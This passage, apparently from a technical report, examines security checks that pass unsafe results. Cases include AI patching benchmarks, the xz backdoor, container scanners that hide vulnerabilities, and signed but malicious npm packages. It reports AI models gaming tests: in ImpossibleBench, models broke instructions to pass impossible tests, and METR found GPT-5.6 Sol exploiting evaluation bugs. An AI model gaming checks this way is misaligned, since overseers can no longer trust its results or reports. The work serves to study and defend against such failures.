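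Security tests that reject valid fixes have already distorted the results of one benchmark. *CVE-Bench* measures how well AI models fix 20 published flaws in Python projects, using security tests that fail on the flawed version and pass on the project developers' fix. In May, a correction to *CVE-Bench* (2026) reported that five of the tests had rejected valid alternative fixes. After the benchmark's developer corrected them, each model's success rate rose by three to seven percentage points.

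A team that wants safe software can accept some wrongly rejected patches, because a person can still review them. If the tests wrongly pass a patch, the team is likely to close the bug report and stop looking. Both errors matter to researchers comparing models, since either can make one model look better than another.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

A model that writes a shallow patch may have set out to satisfy the test, or it may have failed to find the cause of the crash. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this uncertainty by changing tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to put the written task first and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A model could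 pass only by breaking these instructions, so the researchers called its pass rate the cheating rate.

They altered two existing sets of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains bugs from real projects with many files. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of a single test, and the "conflicting" version added a second test that contradicted the first. For SWE-bench, they also ran the altered tests on the original solution and the unrepaired code, and dropped any task where either passed.

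GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

These rates come from tasks that can't be passed honestly, so they don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on most ordinary tasks. A model that can solve a problem properly has less need to find another way to pass. But someone who asks an agent to repair a flaw doesn't know in advance whether the agent can do it, and the hardest tasks are most like those in ImpossibleBench.

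The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the short problems. With a looser prompt, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 1% under the strict one. Some of that cheating may have been an attempt to follow instructions, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. This explanation doesn't apply to the SWE-bench results above, which came from a strict prompt.

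GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by asking for a human. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These results support Meta's suggestion that a repair system should be able to give up. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, and their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

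Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, though the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Using other AI models to detect cheating was less reliable: they caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where cheating was far more common.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallowed.

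| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

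Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting them all as successes gives it credit for tasks it didn't properly solve. METR therefore relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

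OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The standard method also depends on catching the cheating. Any attempt in which METR missed the cheating counted as a success under all three methods, so even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

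## Software packages with clean scans, good scores and valid signatures

Most programs include a lot of code that their developers didn't write. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, cite an industry estimate that even smaller applications now contain an average of 180 outside components. Most companies couldn't read all of that code, so they use automatic checks to decide which packages, or ready-made pieces of software, to accept. Three common checks look for known flaws, good development habits and a verified origin, but a package written to do harm can pass all three.

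### What the three checks cover

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages in a piece of software and looks each one up in databases of published flaws. O'Reilly's *Securing Your Container Images* describes this as the basic job of a scanner for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The scanner cannot match a flaw that nobody has published.

A practice score rates the project that makes the package. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) examines the Open Source Security Foundation's tool of that name, which monitors the security health of open-source projects. Scorecard rates up to 18 practices from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings, giving the most critical practice four times the weight of the least important ones. Some ratings are based on whether something is present. One check looks for a file named SECURITY.md, and in 2022 another looked for the project's name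 on the list of projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service.

Signed provenance is a record of how a package was made. The build system, which turns source code into the finished file, records which source it used and which steps it ran, then signs the record. Anyone can verify that the record is genuine and belongs to that file.

| Check | Question it answers | Unsafe package that can pass |
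|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Do the listed components have published flaws? | One with a backdoor that nobody has reported |
| Practice score | Does the project follow certain habits? | One whose hard-working maintainer is malicious |
| Signed provenance | Which build system made this file, and from which source? | One from a genuine build that an attacker has got into |

### The xz backdoor

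xz Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems. In early 2024 two of its releases contained a backdoor, hidden code that gives an intruder a way in. It worked through SSH, the remote login protocol. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, explain that an attacker could run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in first.

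Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) dates the first contributions to late 2021. They were small fixes and improvements that looked legitimate. In 2022 two other people began pressing the maintainer, Lasse Collin, on the project's mailing list to share control with Jia Tan. *Closing the Chain* (2025) treats them as suspected sock puppets (false identities controlled by the attackers). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) links to messages from May and June of that year. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in March 2023, built a release for the first time.

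Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first backdoored release of xz, 5.6.0, to late February 2024 and the second, 5.6.1, to 9 March. Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, described it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Most of the hidden code was in the project's public source repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression project needs such files, some of them deliberately damaged, and reviewers can't read them like ordinary code. But no test in version 5.6.0 used the files containing the hidden code.

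The instruction that unpacked the hidden code and added it to the library was only in the release archives, the bundles that Linux distributions download and build. Anyone reviewing the repository would have seen some odd test files and nothing that ran them. Comparing an archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instruction, but release archives often contain generated build files that the repository lacks, so a difference was not suspicious in itself.

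OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, was also fuzzing xz, but in July 2023 Jia Tan disabled ifunc in the OSS-Fuzz builds. This feature lets a program choose between versions of a function as it starts, and the backdoor later used it to take control. Jia Tan had also become the project's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, so a warning would probably have gone to the attacker.

Fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor even with the original settings. The hidden code entered the library only when someone built a package for certain Linux distributions from the release archive, and it activated only inside the SSH server. A fuzzer that builds the library from the repository and feeds it compressed data would never run the backdoor. A backdoor that works properly also doesn't cause the crashes that fuzzers look for.

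The hidden code did not always work properly. Valgrind, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors, reported some in version 5.6.0, and the program crashed in some configurations. The release manager presented changes in 5.6.1 as fixes and adjusted the hidden code to match. An attacker was therefore among the people responsible for responding to the tool's warnings. Changing the code to silence them was an adversarial Goodhart effect.

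Freund was using a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, when he noticed that SSH logins were taking a lot of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered the Valgrind errors. The SSH server doesn't normally use xz's library, but Debian and several other distributions had modified the server so that it loaded the library. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, traced the delay to the library and published his report on 29 March. Few distributions had adopted the two releases by then, and most of those only in pre-release versions.

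None of the three kinds of check would likely have stopped these releases. Vulnerability databases had no entry for the backdoor until Freund found it, so scanners could not recognise it before then. Scorecard gives credit for regular activity by a project's members, so Jia Tan's work would have counted in the project's favour. A check for the project's name on the OSS-Fuzz list would still have found it after the change of settings.

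A valid signature would not have helped either. In a reply to Freund's report, Liguori (2024) warned that the malicious person clearly had access to the project's signing key. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring signatures from two of three maintainers for such releases, though it bases this on analysis rather than a reconstruction of the attack. The rule would have forced the attackers to recruit or deceive a second person, but it would have added little if that person had approved the archive without comparing it with the source. A project with one long-standing maintainer might also struggle to find two more.

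### Container images that scanned clean

Scanners can also miss flaws that are already in their databases. Four security specialists demonstrated this at the European KubeCon conference in 2023, in a talk called "Malicious Compliance". Class Central's *Malicious Compliance* describes how changing the way people build a container image could produce vastly different scan results. The scanners relied on the records that package managers leave when they install software. If those records were missing or incomplete, a scanner listed fewer packages, looked up fewer flaws and could report a clean image, although the vulnerable software was still there. One of the speakers recalls at Learnk8s that they had more ideas for getting past scanners than time to present them.

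A developer can cause the same false pass by accident. To make an image smaller, they may delete records that the program doesn't need to run, or they may copy a program into the image without using a package manager. A scanner that recognises software only from those records will leave that software out of its list.

The weakness has persisted since the talk. Blaise and Bufalino (2025) returned to it two years later in *Enhancing Software Composition Analysis Resilience Against Container Image Obfuscation*, and in 2026 the creator of a tool called DockerSlim demonstrated it again. According to an online summary of Quest's (2026) talk, *These Are NOT the Vulnerabilities You Are Looking For*, a container went from 9,000 reported vulnerabilities to none, while every one remained exploitable. Hiding the records did not repair any of the flaws, but the claim that all of them remained exploitable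 is doubtful, because many published flaws are in code that a given program never runs.

"No vulnerabilities found" can mean that the scanner recognised the packages and found no published flaws in them, or that it recognised hardly any packages. Readers can more easily tell which if the report also gives how many packages the scanner recognised. If an image contains a whole operating system and the scanner lists three packages, the clean result is very weak evidence that the image is secure.

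### Do higher Scorecard totals go with fewer flaws?

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found that packages with higher Scorecard totals had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what we would expect if good habits make software safer. They compared the scores of 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, as the score accounted for only 4% of the variation.

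Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study can't show whether projects with high scores are more likely to have none. It also compared scores from a single moment with vulnerabilities reported over a package's whole history, including any reported before the project adopted its current practices.

Some of the scores were misleading too. At the time, a project with no automated workflows got full marks on several checks for unsafe workflow settings. Actively maintained projects tended to do worse on two of these checks, probably because they had workflows that could contain mistakes. Scorecard now treats the result as inconclusive when there is nothing to examine.

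A rival explanation for the main result is that well-run or popular projects find and report more of their flaws. On average, the packages in the sample had 72 million downloads and 427 other packages that depended on them directly, so many people had reason to examine them. The researchers suggested both popularity and better detection as possible causes but could not test either. To show that reported flaws can be far fewer than real ones, they cited another team that applied five detection methods to OpenMRS, a medical records system, and found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the standard catalogue listed 11.

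Zahan and Williams returned to the question in 2025 with a much larger sample and a different way of counting flaws.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, all with reported flaws | 146,951 npm projects, with or without flaws |
| Flaws counted | All those ever reported in the package | Those still open in the project or its dependencies |
| Adjusts for popularity, age and size | No | Yes |
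| A higher total goes with | More flaws | Fewer flaws |

The two results can both be right. A well-run project that finds, publishes and fixes a flaw adds one to the count used in 2022 and nothing to the count used in 2025, which is what the rival explanation predicts. But Zahan and Williams changed the sample, the adjustments and the count at once, so their study doesn't establish which change reversed the result.

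Part of the new relationship may also be automatic. The researchers took the number of open flaws from one of Scorecard's own checks, which Scorecard normally includes in the total. If it did so here, the open flaws themselves lowered a project's total. For most projects, the workflow, signing and packaging checks are inconclusive, and Scorecard's 2022 weights would then make the open-flaws check about 13% of the total. Ten open flaws would lower such a project's total by 1.3 points, which is a lot when about 90% of the projects score 3.6 or less.

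Code review was an exception to the improvement. Projects that practised it had more open flaws, even compared with similar projects. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers discover more problems, which would again support the rival explanation. However, the count includes already public flaws in other people's packages that the project depends on, and reviewing the project's own code does not uncover those.

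A better test would have the same testers spend equal time searching high- and low-scoring projects, without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that better detection explains part of the 2022 result, but not to treat a high total as evidence of safer code. Both studies counted reported vulnerabilities and did not look for planted backdoors, so they provide little evidence about malicious maintainers.

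### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript projects. They did it in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Developers who used the malicious versions risked having their login credentials stolen. All 84 versions had provenance records with valid signatures.

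The attackers didn't need to forge anything because they got inside the real release process. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for provenance, explains how. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran outsiders' proposed code with the project's own privileges. The attackers' code altered a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attackers' code ran inside it, took the temporary credential that proved the workflow's identity, and published the packages.

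The signed records correctly identified the build machine as hosted by GitHub, the source as TanStack's own repository, and the workflow as the release workflow on the main branch. But they did not establish that the workflow had run only the code TanStack intended. A customer who checked that the package came from the expected builder and repository would have accepted it.

SLSA says several reports were wrong to put the packages at its "Build Level 3", because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache and that build steps can't reach the signing credentials. TanStack's build system met neither of these additional requirements, and SLSA says a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack.

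The organisation has an interest in defending its own standard, and its reply resembles the card industry's claim that breached firms were not really compliant. But SLSA can cite specific written requirements that the build system didn't meet, and it concedes that its levels do not cover the unsafe workflow that let the attackers in. Even a perfectly isolated build can still produce a malicious package if the source code is malicious.

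A much simpler warning sign was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". TanStack's tests had detected a problem, but the attackers' code had already published the packages without waiting for the tests to pass. The usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. Instead, an outside researcher detected the attack publicly within 20 minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of TanStack's account.

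A similar attack hit Red Hat, a large Linux company, on 1 June. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* reports 96 malicious versions of 32 packages, again all with valid provenance. The attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to create short-lived branches, or parallel copies of the source, in three of the company's repositories. On each branch they replaced the release workflow with their own. npm checked that the publish request came from the right repository and a workflow with the right file name, but it didn't check the branch.

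BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* concludes that the packages passed every trust control on their route to users. Red Hat had rules protecting its main branch, but the attackers never touched that branch. A scan for known flaws would not have helped because there was no published vulnerability to match, as Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* points out. Phoenix Security and BoostSecurity both sell security products, but their accounts agree with SafeDep's on how the packages passed those controls.

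### How provenance helps an investigation

Supporters of provenance can reply that it was never meant to certify that code is harmless. It narrows the ways a malicious package could have reached users, so investigators know where to look first. The Red Hat attack is good evidence for this. SafeDep says the root cause was visible in the provenance, because the releases came from unfamiliar temporary branches. A customer who accepted only packages built from the main branch could have rejected all 96. At TanStack, the same rule would have accepted every malicious package, but the record still led investigators to the release workflow, whose failed runs were the next clue.

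Missing provenance can also be informative. *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post by an anonymous blogger, AutoDoc, describes malicious releases of Axios, another JavaScript package. The attacker published them by hand with a stolen credential, so they lacked the provenance that genuine Axios releases carry, and someone who knew to expect it could have noticed it was missing. Provenance also makes it harder to pass off an impostor package as the original, because an outsider can't produce a record naming a repository they don't control.

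In the xz case, Freund first thought that someone had compromised Debian's package, and only later traced the problem to the xz project. With a trustworthy record of how the release archives were built, investigators could have found the source sooner. The record would not have shown whether Jia Tan was malicious or the victim of a break-in. Freund had to judge that from several weeks of the maintainer's activity and messages.

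If distributions had accepted only archives built automatically from the repository, the attackers would have had to put the missing instruction in the repository too, where anyone could read it. They might still have succeeded, since most of the backdoor was already there and nobody had noticed.

SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build a package again from the same source on their own systems and compare the results. At TanStack, a clean rebuild would have produced a different package from the one the attackers published. A distribution that rebuilt its xz package from the release archive could have reproduced the backdoor exactly, but rebuilding from the repository would have produced a library without it.

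## Designing checks that test the property

In all seven cases, people learned that a pass was misleading through evidence the check had not collected. Some of this evidence was easy to get, such as the data an app returned to a stranger.

| Case | Proxy | Property | Source of pressure | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps | Database rules and settings that satisfy a scan | Strangers and other users cannot reach private records | Owners who want a working app online | Outsiders' requests for data |
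| Content Security Policy | A policy header, or a good grade for one | Injected code does not run | Developers who must keep their own scripts working | Tests of the domains that policies trusted |
| Payment-card scans | No disqualifying finding | Attackers cannot steal card details from the shop | Merchants who choose and pay the scanning company | A test shop with planted flaws |
| Certified cryptography | Correct answers and a laboratory's report | Keys and secrets stay secret | Vendors who need a certificate and cannot easily change a certified product | Studies of real keys and chips, and one attempt at normal use |
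| AI-written code | No findings from a static analyser | The code is safe and works | Methods that favour code with no findings | Unit tests and people reading the code |
| AI-written patches | The reported crash stops and existing tests pass | The flaw is gone and the program still works | Agents that retry until they pass | New crashing inputs and unseen tests |
| Software packages | No published flaws, a good practice score, a valid signature | The package does no harm | Attackers inside the project or its release process | A developer curious about slow logins, and outside researchers |

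### Why the proxies failed

Some of the proxies never tracked the property. Known-answer tests give no evidence about whether a chip's keys are hard to guess, and having a Content Security Policy header was never good evidence of protection against injected code. Lovable's first scan had the same fault if, as Palmer wrote, it only checked that a rule existed. These checks could mislead without anyone gaming them. An operator could have found the fault before launch by trying the check on a few examples known to be unsafe.

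In other cases, pressure to pass the check made it a worse proxy for security. PromSec altered code until an analyser had nothing to report, and patching agents retry until the reported crash stops. A clean result from such a loop is weaker evidence of security than a clean result for code that someone wrote without seeing the analyser's findings. The payment-card scans had both problems, because the scanners missed some flaws and vendors competing for merchants' business tolerated others.

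The package cases are the only ones in which attackers set out to get harmful software accepted. Jia Tan had time to change xz's fuzzing settings and to respond to Valgrind's warnings, and the TanStack attackers got valid signatures by using the real release process.

The remedy depends on why the check fails. Planting flaws can reveal a check that never worked, but a good result goes out of date once people start optimising for the check, so the operator also needs hidden tests and repeated audits. If there is an attacker, the operator has to assume that the package has already been through every public scanner, and needs evidence that the attacker cannot produce, such as an independent rebuild from the source.

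### A forbidden action and a permitted one

A designer can begin by writing the property as something that a particular person must not be able to do, such as "Ben cannot read Alice's notes". That wording specifies a person, some data and a result to look for, while "The database is secure" gives a tester nothing to attempt.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Graylog lets ordinary users create access tokens for their own accounts. In some versions, they could also create a token for an administrator's account and so gain the administrator's powers. The server gave the same successful response in both cases, so a test had to compare the person who made the request with the owner of the new token to distinguish a breach from normal use.

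Checks that look for a guard miss this kind of flaw. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that shows invoices only to people who have logged in. The login check works, but nothing checks who owns the invoice, so every customer can read everyone else's. The researchers collected 30 real access-control flaws from open-source web applications and ran two popular static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the code. Neither found any of the 30, although Semgrep reported 6,398 other findings.

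The tester should attempt the forbidden action on the system that people use. The tests of OpenSSL's Dual EC generator and the fuzzing of xz both ran on something other than what users got. For an app, the tester needs the published version or an exact copy with the same settings and database rules.

If a security check tests only forbidden actions, software can pass by doing nothing, like the empty functions that passed CodeQL. The check therefore also has to attempt a permitted action. For example, it should confirm that Alice can read her own note as well as that Ben can't. Joint scores for AI-written code follow the same rule by requiring the code to be both functional and secure.

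### Which tests to hide

Developers need to know what a gate requires, but they don't need to see every test. Unseen tests caught many of the bad patches in Yu and colleagues' study. A platform can publish the rule that users must not read each other's notes, but use new account names and note texts for every run. An app then can't pass by treating a known test account as a special case.

Hidden tests become less effective with use, because each rejection gives the developer or agent some information about them. But models in ImpossibleBench solved fewer ordinary tasks when every test was hidden. A sensible compromise is to show some tests for debugging, keep others hidden for the final decision, and replace the hidden ones from time to time.

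### A validator for a notes app

Suppose an app stores private notes and has no sharing feature. A validator for it needs three visitors: Alice, who owns a note; Ben, who has his own account; and a stranger who has not logged in. Each visitor tries four actions, and the app passes only if all 12 results match the table.

| Visitor | Read Alice's note | Insert a note in Alice's name | Update Alice's note | Delete Alice's note |
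|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Gets no text | No note appears | Text stays the same | Note remains |
| Alice | Gets the text | Note appears | Text changes | Note disappears |
| Ben | Gets no text | No note appears | Text stays the same | Note remains |

The table specifies effects on the data because server responses can be misleading. PostgreSQL often changes no rows and reports no error when an update is forbidden, so a blocked update can look successful. After each attempted change, the validator should read the database table through an administrator's account to check whether the data changed.

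AI testers have also misread server responses. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that took the web's standard success code, 200, as proof of a successful attack, although the page itself said "401 Unauthorized". In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), an agent received a "200 OK" response and reported that a default password worked, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

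Each attempt also needs a new note that definitely exists. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether one user could delete another's passkey, a credential for logging in. It first deleted the passkey from the owner's account, so trying again from the other user's account could not show anything. Another agent kept requesting orders with invented numbers and got "not found" each time, which did not show who can read a real order. The validator avoids both mistakes if it creates a new note through the administrator's account before every attempt.

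To find out whether the validator works, its designer can plant faults in a copy of the app, one at a time.

| Seeded fault | Cells that should fail |
|---|---|
| A rule lets visitors who have not logged in read every note | Stranger reads |
| The insert rule checks that the visitor has logged in, but not whose name is on the note | Ben inserts |
| Row-level security is on, but someone has deleted all the rules | All four of Alice's |

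When Palmer retested Linkable, it had a fault like the one in the top row. A validator with only Alice and Ben would have missed it. A validator without Alice would pass the app that has no rules, which leaks no data but is useless to its owner.

These three faults make six of the 12 cells fail, so we don't yet know whether the other six can detect anything. Turning row-level security off altogether is a good fourth fault, because with the ordinary permissions in place, all eight forbidden cells should fail.

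The designer has to start from a copy in which every cell gives the right result, because an existing error can hide a planted one. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written access policies into a form a computer can check. Its verifier detected 915 of 918 planted faults, and the three it missed were in places where it had already reported an error. Similarly, if the notes app already had a rule that let strangers read everything, that rule would hide the same fault if the designer planted it again.

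Even a perfect result covers only one table and three kinds of visitor. It doesn't cover a search page, an exported file or a view that ignores the table's rules. For an app used by organisations, like the one in Kurtoğlu's example, the test would also need a visitor who belongs to two organisations. An app with 20 tables and five kinds of visitor has 400 cells, which is too many for a person to test after every change but manageable for a program.

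### Planting flaws to test security tools

Software developers have long used a similar method, called mutation testing, to judge their tests. They make small faulty changes to a program, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (Ami, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to nine static analysers that look for misuse of cryptography in Java code.

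Researchers collected 105 known kinds of cryptographic misuse from 20 years of research papers and industry documents. For 19 of these, they wrote a program that could express the same mistake in many different ways and insert it into real software. One mistake was to use DES, an old and insecure cipher. The simplest version passes the name "DES" to Java. Another passes "des", which Java treats the same way, and another stores the name in a variable first. The program produced 20,303 of these inserted mistakes, called mutants, in about 15 minutes, spread over 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java project.

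The researchers then examined a random sample of 350 mutants that the analysers had missed, and traced them to 19 flaws in the tools. They counted something as a flaw only if the tool's documentation listed that misuse as one it detects. CryptoGuard, for example, detected "DES" but not "des". Across the nine tools, the 19 flaws appeared 76 times. In 45 of those cases, the tool could detect the plainest version of the mistake, so a test using only that version would have missed the flaw.

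CryptoGuard detected only 871 of the 2,515 mutants, or planted flaws, in Android apps, mainly because it did not read all the code in apps split across several files, as most modern Android apps are. It also skipped any code whose package name ended in "android", which excluded the apps of LinkedIn and the password manager LastPass. The researchers repaired both faults before the main test. Without the planted flaws, a user would have had little reason to suspect that a clean report covered only part of an app.

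The results don't show how often these tools miss real mistakes, because nobody knows whether developers make each kind of mistake as often as it appears among the mutants. The researchers found code in real projects that resembled most of the mutants, although some of the mutants look contrived. They also found similar code in a post from a developer who had tried several versions of a faulty certificate check to get an app past Google Play's review. One of those versions contained a security check that could never run, and some analysers accepted it because they did not determine whether the check could run.

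More recently, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write the variants in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*. Some variants kept the program's behaviour, some repaired its flaw, and some added a new flaw. A sound analyser should give the same report if the behaviour is unchanged, drop its warning if the flaw is repaired, and add a warning if there is a new flaw. The method found 66 faults in six analysers for Java and Rust, and developers have confirmed or fixed 32 of them.

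One of those faults came from an update to Rust's own tools, which made an analyser called LockBud warn about code that was no longer flawed. The check went wrong because the software around it changed, even though nobody had put pressure on it. An operator should therefore repeat the seeded tests after every major update and after every change to the gate. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), which tests scanners that search code for passwords and keys, likewise treats a plausible one-line fix as only a hypothesis until someone reruns the tests that found the original defect.

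*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tests analysers by rewriting programs without changing their behaviour, and reports a fault if the analyser's verdict changes. Nobody needs to know the correct verdict to run this test. But an analyser that misses the flaw in both versions passes, so the method can't replace testing with planted flaws.

Designers can also plant faults in the gate itself. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) alters the statements that make a verifier refuse bad input. If someone disables a refusal and the verifier's tests all still pass, those tests can't detect that the refusal has stopped working. For the notes app, the designer could remove the comparison for Ben's insert and confirm that the second seeded fault now gets through.

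The payment-card industry's Council also tests scanners on planted flaws, yet scanners it had approved still certified BuggyCart. Vendors know when they are taking the Council's test and can prepare for it. To learn how a check performs in daily use, an operator should submit planted flaws unannounced, as an ordinary customer would.

### What 300 clean audits prove

Planting flaws tests whether a check can detect the faults its designer thought of. To learn how many unsafe items get through in practice, the operator has to take a random sample of the items that passed and examine each thoroughly, using a better method than the check does.

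Suppose auditors examine 300 randomly chosen apps that passed and find nothing wrong with any. If a share p of all passing apps were unsafe, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a fraction p of passing apps are unsafe, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no unsafe apps is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If more than about 1% of passing apps were unsafe, a clean sample would therefore turn up less than one time in 20. After a clean sample, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of passes are false. They can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the sample size. One unsafe app in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

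With a 1% limit, a platform with a million passing apps could still have 10,000 unsafe ones, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean audits. But much smaller samples can expose a bad gate. On the fictional platform, where 60 of the 1,000 passing apps were unsafe, 49 random audits would have had at least a 95% chance of including an unsafe one.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every unsafe app in the sample. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. If they miss as large a share as CodeQL did in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, they could find nothing in 300 apps even if 10% were unsafe. The auditors can estimate their detection rate by adding apps with planted flaws to the sample, provided those flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

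The auditors also have to draw the sample at random. Complaints are no substitute, because people rarely complain about a pass. The result describes the apps only on the day the sample was drawn. If owners later learn which changes satisfy the scan, the share of false passes can rise while the company keeps advertising the old figure. Because the operator benefits from a low figure, it is better for someone else to choose the sample and publish the result.

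Lovable could run such an audit on its own records. It would sample 300 apps that had just passed the automatic checks, make a private copy of each, and run a matrix like the one for the notes app. That would show what share of passing apps are open to strangers, which none of the outside studies could measure.

### AI agents as penetration testers

Skilled testers are expensive, which is the main obstacle to auditing hundreds of apps. Several companies besides Aikido now offer AI agents that attack a running app. Replit's agent attacks the app from outside while another agent reviews the code. Replit warns in its documentation that a code scan "is not a complete security review".

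Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. This version cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour advertised in the study is for a cheaper version, which finished behind five of the ten people and got nearly half its reports wrong.

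ARTEMIS missed one serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. The flaw let an intruder take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which the agent could not use well. The agent reported some minor faults in the same page and moved on. It also found a flaw that all the professionals missed, on an old server that their browsers would not open. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer agents may be better at using graphical pages.

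Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none of them found more than 13, and most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. They had ten hours each, while a normal test lasts one or two weeks. Still, a clean report from one expert after a short test would have been weak evidence that the network was secure.

Yang and colleagues tested newer models on 132 real flaws in which software failed to enforce its own rules about who may do what, the kind of flaw that exposed Graylog's tokens and many Lovable databases. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23.11% of its attempts. Sixty-nine of the flaws were not found by any of the six agents, with or without access to the source code.

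The agents had only one try per setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5, so they may have missed some flaws because they were rushed. The researchers therefore gave ten of the unsolved flaws to a larger group of agents, with an hour and $50 for each attempt. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by the stronger GPT-6 Astra, so the study can't show what that model would have found.

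The researchers had also removed the programs' names and other identifying clues. When they put the names back for 20 flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%, partly because agents recalled what they knew about those programs and their past flaws. A newly built app has no such history to recall, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

A clean report from such an agent would prove little. If an app has a 10% chance of having a flaw of this kind, and the agent finds 23% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance only to about 7.9%. A confirmed attack is much more informative, since it proves that the flaw exists.

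Agents failed most often because they did not work out the app's rules, which accounted for about 35% of failed attempts. On Gitea, a site for sharing code, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but never realised that a certain user should not be able to see an unpublished release. Giving agents a table of who may do what might prevent some of these failures. It wouldn't help with most of the others, in which agents followed the wrong lead, lost track of their accounts or misjudged their own results.

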